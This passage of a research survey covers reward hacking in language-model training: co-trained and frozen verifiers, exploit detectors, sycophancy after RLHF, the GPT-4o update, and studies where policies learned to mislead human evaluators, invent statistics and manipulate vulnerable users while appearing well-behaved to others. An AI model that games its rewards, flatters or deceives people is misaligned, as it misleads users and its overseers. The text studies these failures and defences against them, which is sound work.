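Cooper's 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, VerifyRM, reads the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues first trained it on about 58,700 solutions on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict. This filter removed 5,883 solutions that only Qwen3-4B accepted, many of which were probably correct answers written in an unusual form. VerifyRM still classified 89.4% of the benchmark solutions correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

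During policy training, each problem goes through five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions.
2. VerifyRM scores them, and the policy update favours solutions that score above the group's average, with a KL penalty.
3. The system picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts.
4. An assistant language model rewrites this solution with faulty reasoning and a wrong result. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
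5. VerifyRM trains on the pair, using the same loss as for human comparisons, to score the accepted solution above the rewrite.

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. One solution ends in "1/2", and another ends in an equivalent expression that Math-Verify can't parse. The assistant might turn the first into a solution that ends in 2/3, and VerifyRM learns from that pair. The second solution never enters a pair, but VerifyRM can still give it a high score in step 2, while the checker alone would have given it no reward.

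A weak policy produces fewer correct solutions, so a larger share of the solutions the checker accepts are wrong. Half the benchmark solutions were correct, and so were 96% of those the checker accepted. If only one in ten benchmark solutions were correct and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about 72% of the accepted solutions would be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that measured a precision of at least 99% for such checkers on mathematics, so the problem may be smaller on ordinary solutions.

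Step 4 uses the checker's rejection as evidence that the rewrite is wrong, although 28% of the solutions the checker rejected on the benchmark were correct. Most rewrites are probably wrong anyway because the assistant is instructed to produce an incorrect result.

Cooper also doesn't label the policy's own exploits. The wrong solution in each pair is a rewritten correct one, which may look quite different from the exploits that fool VerifyRM. If all 16 solutions to a problem are exploits, the checker accepts none of them, and the reward model isn't updated on that problem. As with the endless rallies in Pong, the updates have to stop an exploit before it takes over, because they help little afterwards.

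### Cooper against a frozen reward model and the checker

Hong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 10,000 problems from the DeepMath dataset. They tested the models on GSM8K, SVAMP, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Math Odyssey, which range from elementary to competition problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen | Llama |
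|---|---|---|
| no training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| frozen VerifyRM | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9% for the frozen Qwen run, but its five scores average 29.2%. The model's accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 20.2% before training to 1.4% after.

The frozen run collapsed after about 120 steps, with its reward rising to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on MATH500 began to fall. Cooper's average reward stayed around 0.5. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, almost the same as the frozen model's. As in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, accuracy on a fixed test set didn't show whether a policy could exploit the reward model.

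Cooper's advantage over the checker alone was only about half a point on each model. Hong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the difference could easily be noise. The experiment gives good evidence that continual updates prevented a collapse, but little evidence that a developer who already has a checker should add a learned reward model. The case for adding one may be stronger outside mathematics, since Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers recognised 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science.

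A learned verifier can also help without retraining. TinyV, a system in the survey, consults a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier only when the checker rejects a solution. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer, but the reported results don't include how often the verifier accepted wrong solutions. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) found that a policy rewarded by its trained verifier stayed ahead of one rewarded by Math-Verify on a competition benchmark.

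It is hard to predict which frozen verifiers will fail. Huang and colleagues, also in the survey, found that a policy exploited a verifier that wrote out its judgement but not one that returned a score directly. VerifyRM also returns a score directly, but the policy trained against it exploited it.

### Adding a detector to a frozen reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a second network to recognise answers that exploit it. They tested three exploits: sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), overlong answers, and gaming the tests that grade code.

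In the first stage, an adversary and a detector train against each other. The adversary starts as a copy of the untrained policy and learns to get high scores from the frozen reward model while avoiding detection. The detector reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to tell the adversary's exploits from answers that people preferred. An answer counts as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer and the activations it produces differ from those of the rejected answer in an unusual direction. The detector also keeps training on earlier exploits that were hard for it to recognise, much as AlphaStar's main agents kept playing old opponents.

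In the second stage, the detector is frozen too, and an ordinary policy trains on

$$\text{score} = r \times A^{\gamma}$$

where r is the reward model's score, A is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity. In a test on high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, answers with those values would keep 79% and 4% of their reward.

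The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Results for two other models with 7 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code answers that gamed the tests | Code passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| frozen reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
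| reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| frozen reward model with detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the adversary's exploits, so the last two rows compare two ways of using the same exploits. The detector reduced exploitation more and kept nearly all the helpfulness.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to retraining being a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the detector checks every answer during training. But the detector, like the retrained reward model, is frozen in the second stage, and a policy could learn to fool both. Beigi and colleagues expect the detector's training against an adversary to have prepared it for this. However, the KataGo attackers kept beating networks that had trained on earlier attacks, which is a reason for caution. The experiment also retrained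 the reward model only once, so it doesn't show how the detector compares with Cooper's continual updates.

### What each method needs and misses

Cooper needs a reference answer for every problem, a checker, and an assistant model to write the wrong solutions. Writing those solutions and updating the reward model take extra computing, which Hong and colleagues say may limit how well Cooper scales. The detector can work on open-ended tasks, but it needs human comparisons, access to the reward model's activations, and an independent measure of quality to confirm that its examples of good answers are good. Beigi and colleagues report that training took about 72 hours on eight A40 graphics chips, or 576 chip-hours. The developer also has to tune the detector's severity, because setting it too high penalises genuine answers.

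A detector may miss exploits unlike those the adversary found. Beigi and colleagues measured the chance that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where guessing gives 0.5. Detectors trained on one kind of exploit and tested on another scored 0.75–0.77 between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55–0.62 between either of these and code gaming.

The detector can also miss exploits that raters like, since these resemble the answers people preferred. Cooper's labels avoid this bias because flattery and presentation do not affect the checker's result.

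Combining the methods would be difficult because retraining a reward model changes the activations that the detector uses. Beigi and colleagues list jointly updated reward models among the cases where their method may not apply.

### Bad reasoning, open-ended tasks and faulty checkers

A solution can reach the right answer through mistakes that cancel out. Cooper may then use it as the preferred solution in a training pair, which trains the reward model to score flawed reasoning highly.

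*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect of incomplete checks on a task where a program could exactly check both the result and the explanation. Policies had to cite the features that determined a decision. Training on the exact check raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871. Under a weaker check, which tested only whether the cited features were sufficient, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough, so it passed without identifying the ones that mattered. When only the outcome earned reward, 137 of 150 training steps gave the policy nothing to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714.

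Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, address this gap, but a policy can exploit them too. In *VeriGate* (2026), a policy trained on such a model's scores had rapidly rising rewards while its rate of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. VeriGate avoided this by using the step scores only when every solution in a group had failed the answer check.

Many tasks, such as writing proofs, have no final answer to compare. Developers train models to verify written proofs, and some have a model judge answers to open-ended questions against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that as a policy trained on medical questions with a weak judge, the judge's mistakes grew from 39% to 65% of the criteria it newly credited. A stronger judge prevented that growth. But other judges that had not seen the criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts,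 so a better judge didn't make up for an incomplete list of criteria.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from deterministic checkers as reliable and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them, but Gupta and Joshi collect many exceptions. One mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. In a sample of database-query problems, 62% had annotation errors. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Retraining a reward model on labels with such errors would teach it the same mistakes.

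Occasional access to a more reliable check helps only partly. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every ten steps let a policy recover from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept using the trigger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the policy's update. This reduced exploits and increased correctness in small simulated decision problems, which are much simpler than training a language model.

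### Other co-trained evaluators and the state of the evidence

PRIME, a 2025 system, separately supports Cooper's approach. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), PRIME updates a process reward model during training, using the policy's own solutions and their checkable outcomes. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME's finding that a process reward model trained beforehand loses accuracy as the policy changes.

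Co-training can also create new exploits. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to write code and to judge pairs of programs, using real tests to label both tasks. If the judge trained on pairs of two wrong programs, the model could earn easy rewards by writing empty programs and correctly judging them wrong. The training therefore uses only pairs with at least one correct program.

Li and colleagues retrained a judge on short strings that had made it accept wrong answers. Over ten training runs, this cut the judge's average number of false acceptances from 655 to 42, and it prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge across two datasets. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

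Several other groups train the policy and evaluator together. *RL Tango* alternates between updating a solver and a verifier, while *SPARK* (2025) and *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues) each combine both roles in one model. All three papers criticise the usual practice of developing the evaluator separately or freezing it. Their methods differ too much from Cooper's to count as reproductions of its result.

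As of October 2026, there seems to be no prominent independent reproduction of Cooper or Adversarial Reward Auditing. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites neither, although preference-trained reward models were mostly outside its scope. They found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The Cooper and Adversarial Reward Auditing experiments also used Qwen models.

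## When the people giving feedback can be misled

Retraining corrects an exploit only if the new labels mark it as bad. On open-ended tasks, those labels come from people, who may like the exploit, as the raters in the toy example liked padding. An evaluator that scores the exploit highly then predicts their labels accurately, so retraining won't correct it.

Sycophancy can be an exploit of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it more common. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with a user's false belief, r the reward model's score and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training to the optimum changes the share by

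$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Under light optimisation, this depends only on which group has the higher average score, but under hard optimisation a few very high scores can determine whether m₁ or m₀ is larger.

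Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user, and every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% score 4, perhaps because those 5% flatter the user unusually well. The agreeing answers average 0.2, so a developer who compared averages would conclude that the reward model favours correction.

| Penalty weight β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
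| before training | 20% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 84% |

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that the policies' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They attribute these scores to the reward model learning the raters' preference for agreement. Their analysis treats the reward model as fixed, so it does not cover retraining.

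### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model, the sycophantic one Lambert describes, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

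OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also used fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

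A small change in weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal carries 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

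Before release, OpenAI ran three kinds of test that bear on the problem:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those that decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

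OpenAI released the update because users responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. The tests had the same weakness as Anthropic's check, which used two reward models, each trained on half of one dataset. If users liked flattery during training, they were likely to like it in the tests.

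The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. But it shows that even a very large number of fresh ratings from real users does not necessarily push a policy away from an exploit.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an early trial to users who wanted to give direct feedback.

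According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company targeted sycophancy directly by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with the faster model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These are the company's own figures, and the offline test resembles the conversations it trained on. Other parts of the training differed between the models, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop.

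Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from rising during training. In the invented example at β = 0.5, taking about 1.5 points off every agreeing answer would hold agreement at 20%. A developer can apply such a penalty only after identifying the exploit, and only where a grader can recognise that the user's belief is false. The penalty would not affect any other habit that raters like.

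### Wrong answers that look right

Users can enjoy flattery and still recognise it when someone points it out. A wrong answer with a convincing argument is harder for a rater to mark down. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes policies better at producing such answers. They used two tasks where they could establish the truth separately:

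- In question answering, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- In programming, the policy wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the code. The benchmark's own tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was correct.

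The policies had 7 billion parameters. For question answering, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another on a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human judgements about as closely as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

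The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students with Python experience. They earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of a policy had written an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
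| questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

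When answering questions, the trained policies invented statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers than the original policy, which sometimes contradicted itself. Their programs had more complicated control flow and fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original policy's program.

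Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, against 540), and in each setting at least 71% of them made more errors after the policy was trained. When Wen and colleagues used the same training procedure but rewarded true correctness, the policies gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

The researchers kept their rewards fixed and did not test retraining. But if a developer had asked the same evaluators to label the trained policy's answers to these questions, they would have marked roughly two-thirds of its wrong answers as right, compared with fewer than half of the wrong answers it gave before training. Labels on the latest policy's output are usually the most useful, but here they would have been less accurate than labels on the original output.

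An automatic detector did not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that reads a model's internal activations and that had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own policies, it did little better than guessing.

Later work has found the same split between approval and honesty in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a large increase over the baseline. In a test with shopping advice, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

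### The case for a clean, frozen evaluator

If labels get worse as the policy gets better at misleading people, a developer might do better to freeze an evaluator trained on earlier, sounder labels. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) supports this with an experiment on seven small tasks, four on grids and three with simulated robots. In each task, the policy observed a reward with a fault that it could exploit.

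The researchers first trained a reward model on experience that was free, or almost free, of the exploit. For the grids, they removed the faulty feature, and for the robots, they used random movement, which almost never triggered the fault. They then froze the reward model and let the policy keep learning from the model's scores in the faulty version of the task. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" policy on the true reward.

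| Task | Fault in the observed reward | Frozen reward model against the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| pushing a box upwards | a button pays +5 but leads the policy to push the box down | matched |
| collecting diamonds | a switch makes worthless rocks pay +10 | matched |
| reaching a goal past a supervisor | a forbidden shortcut costs points only if the supervisor is present | collapsed |
| watering tomatoes | a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | fell, but the comparison is not fair |
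| moving a robot arm to a target | holding the arm in one small area pays +50 | matched |
| running on four legs | hard impacts at speed add a bonus | matched |
| running on two legs | running with the front tip low adds a bonus | matched |

The diamond task shows why freezing can help. In the clean version, the reward per step is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. A reward model that learned these values and then stopped learning still scores rocks at about −1 after the policy finds the switch. A reward model that kept learning would learn the new observed reward of +10 for rocks. It would fit its data well and teach the policy to collect rocks. The observed reward here corresponds to feedback from a rater whom the policy has learned to fool.

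Opryshko and colleagues did not run this continually updated reward model, but they argue that it would learn the faulty bonus and do no better than a policy trained directly on the observed reward, which exploited the fault. The argument is convincing for these tasks, because every label after the exploit repeats the fault. Human raters vary more, and some would still mark an exploit down.

The frozen model failed where clean training had not taught it the true goal. In the supervisor task, a supervisor was always present during clean training, so the reward model never saw the shortcut taken without one. It should have learned that the shortcut is always bad, but once the supervisor was sometimes absent, nine of ten policies did worse than the worst oracle run. The tomato task is not a clear test, because the researchers gave their own method an accurate model of the world but did not give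 one to the frozen reward model.

Errors also appeared in tasks where the average result was good. In one of the ten runs of the four-legged robot, the policy exploited the frozen reward model until the predicted reward was far above anything achievable. The policy's true performance collapsed, as in the frozen Atari tests.

The experiments are small. The grid-task networks had two layers of 128 units and trained by default for 10,000 steps in each of the clean and faulty versions. The robot tasks ran for up to a million steps. Freezing also depended on having data from before the exploit. It keeps later bad labels out of an evaluator but cannot remove errors the evaluator has already learned. Wen and colleagues' reward models were also frozen, and their policies still learned to mislead people because the errors were there from the start.

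### A frozen reference beside the updated evaluator

Opryshko and colleagues' main method tries to keep learning while screening out corrupted experience. It uses a frozen copy of the current evaluator as the reference for each decision:

1. The policy acts and receives a reward. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the system keeps the experience for training.
2. If the two differ, the system makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
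3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with a frozen copy of the current reward model and value network.
4. It keeps the experience only if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

This method avoided the exploits and performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks, including the supervisor task. In the diamond task, for example, a policy that learns from a rewarded rock collects rocks, and it scores lower on the reference than a policy that collects diamonds.

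A simpler rule, which discarded every experience whose reward surprised the reward model, did worse. The policy never reached the best performance because some surprises were useful information. Similarly, a developer who threw out every human label that disagreed with the old evaluator would throw out the corrections that justify retraining. Step 2 gives the system a way to tell these corrections from misleading labels by looking at the behaviour that a label would encourage.

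Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the reference's estimate of any policy's true return is never off by more than ε, the system never rejects an experience that would improve the true return by more than 2ε, and never accepts one that would lower it by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so many small losses could add up. The reference also changes as the system accepts new experience.

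The method depends heavily on its starting point. With no clean training, it did no better than the ordinary learner. If the original reward model already values an exploit, the check will not catch it. In one cited example, a policy in a boat-racing game collected boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. In the supervisor task, raising the number of supervisors from 1 to 10 made detection less reliable, although the extra supervisors changed only how the task looked.

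With the checks, training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. These results don't show whether the method would work for a chatbot. Training two copies of a large language model for each doubtful label would be very expensive, though a developer could check labels in batches.

### Expert raters and more time

A developer can also try to get better labels, for example by using experts. The GPT-4o testers offer some support for this, since they were the only people in OpenAI's accounts who sensed a problem before the release. They were judging a finished model, though, and their impression was vague enough for the company to overrule it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were competent at their tasks and were still misled, but the study did not compare people of different ability, so we can't tell from it how much more expertise would help.

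Experts may never see the worst behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An expert who chats as an ordinary user would see the good behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

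The evidence on whether giving evaluators more time prevents them from being misled is mixed. Wen and colleagues took the correct answers for their question-answering task from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, treating their careful, combined judgement as the truth. But their task-specific reward model had also learned from people without a time limit, and the policy trained on it increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points, about the same as the policy trained on quick public preferences. Untimed labels therefore did not stop the policy from learning to mislead. The people it misled had three minutes each, so the study does not show how well they would have done with an hour.

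Giving raters more time is also expensive. If each comparison took 30 minutes instead of five, Meta's weekly batches would need about 1,250 full-time raters instead of 210.

### Assisted judging

Wen and colleagues list several ways a language model could help a person judge an answer: breaking the task into parts, writing test cases, criticising the answer, or debating it with another model. They note that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, and they did not test the methods either.

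OpenAI's GPT-5 work gives some indirect evidence. To measure factual errors, OpenAI used a language model with web access as a grader, then asked people to check the claims the grader extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more factual errors than the people did.

This suggests that a model with good sources can catch errors that people miss. The comparison doesn't measure how well people judge with the grader's help, and OpenAI gives no numerical breakdown of the disagreements. People checked only claims the grader had picked out, so the comparison would not reveal errors the grader overlooked.

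### Waiting to see whether advice worked

People can often judge advice better once they know the results of following it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The customer could not see the features but had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and asked questions before buying a product or leaving.

The researchers measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable product cost $600 would get a utility of 0.75.

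During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the rater. When it rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and utility rose together.

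Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in the two ways on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that recorded only the first row would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots, or a slight preference for the worse one.

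Training used simulated outcomes, which is much faster than waiting for real purchases. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive to mislead, as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. For example, raising a customer's hopes does not change whether the simulated television has an 8K screen.

The chatbots in the human study learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the study tests the labels and not a retrained evaluator. Shopping is also an easy case because the buyer soon finds out whether the product has the feature. Medical or career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and many other things affect the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage decisions will need more elaborate simulations.

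After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, though neither of its accounts of the episode includes a test of this approach. Long-term satisfaction is a better guide than a thumbs-up given seconds after an answer, but only if users eventually learn which advice was bad.

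## When a model supplies its own training judgements

Expert raters are expensive and real outcomes arrive late, so several groups have used language models to judge the answers that a policy trains on. The judge can be a separate model, the policy itself, or a verifier, in which case developers alternate between training the verifier and training the policy.

### A fixed judge for fresh answers

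Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reward model, by raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers usually collect the pairs in advance, so the policy gets no feedback on the answers it has since learned to write. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had a language model label new pairs throughout training:

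1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A larger language model, the judge, compares them. It does this twice with the order swapped, because judges can favour a position, and the system averages the results.
3. The policy takes one DPO step on the labelled pair and moves on to new prompts.

Although the answers are always new, the judge is a frozen evaluator, which developers can correct only by replacing it or rewriting its instructions. Guo and colleagues shortened answers by telling the judge to prefer short or very short ones. The average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40 respectively, but human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26.

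The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the usual judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the online policy to one trained on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs in 64% of comparisons, and preferred the other policy in 8%. But the online policy also had a different labeller and an unlimited supply of labels, so its fresh answers may not explain the whole difference.

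Another run partly separates these causes. The researchers kept the online DPO procedure but took the labels from a frozen reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model, but won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained with the language-model judge. So the quality of the evaluator mattered as well as the freshness of the answers.

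The judge's size also had a large effect. The table shows the online policy's win rates on summaries, as assessed by Gemini Pro, a Google model that was not used in the training.

| Judge during training | Against the starting model | Against DPO on fixed human labels | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

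When the judge was no larger than the policy it trained, the policy still improved on its starting point but usually lost to the one trained on old human labels. Human raters scored the two policies closer together, at 3.41 and 3.46, but by either measure fresh answers did not make up for a weak judge.

### One model that answers and judges

A frozen judge can't improve while the policy does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove this limit by using one model, Llama 2 70B, as both policy and judge.

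People supplied the starting point. The model first trained on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had drafted the judging examples itself, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had. Training then ran in rounds:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each one.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5 three times, and the system averages the scores.
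4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model answers and judges in the next round.

The pairs contained answers but no judgements, so the model's judging could improve only as a side effect.

| | After human data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
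| agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate and the length of the answers both doubled, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. Model judges often favour long answers, so GPT-4 could have had the same preference as the model it was assessing. Scores on GSM8K, which has checkable answers, did not improve. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found the same trend as GPT-4.

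The human-checked examples produced most of the improvement in judging, raising agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added another 3 points. A separate model, Anthropic's Claude 2, helped decide when to stop training by comparing the latest answers with earlier ones every 200 steps. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-training and did not test whether the model could exploit its own scores. They expect the gains to level off in realistic settings.

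### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, argues that the loop levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. The paper adds a third role, the meta-judge, which the same model also plays.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and scores each one eleven times, with written reasons. The system picks the answer whose scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer in pairs, and the best and worst judgements become a DPO pair for training the judge. To stop answers from getting longer, the system takes the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

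The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared the loop with and without judge training. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length.

| Round | Judge not trained | Judge trained |
|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Average length stayed near 2,000 characters in both versions. Without judge training, the gains nearly stopped in the fourth round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts that GPT-4 also judges, that version fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, which is within the margin of error. The version with judge training reached 29.1%.

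Only the first two rounds trained the judge, but that was enough for its scores to drift upward. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge favoured the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers measured this average on answers from the original Llama model, so better answers can't explain the rise.

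When scores bunch near the maximum, it is harder to tell good answers from very good ones. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement it saw first, and the researchers say this bias hindered further improvement in the third round. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. The loop had no data that could show its scores were too high.

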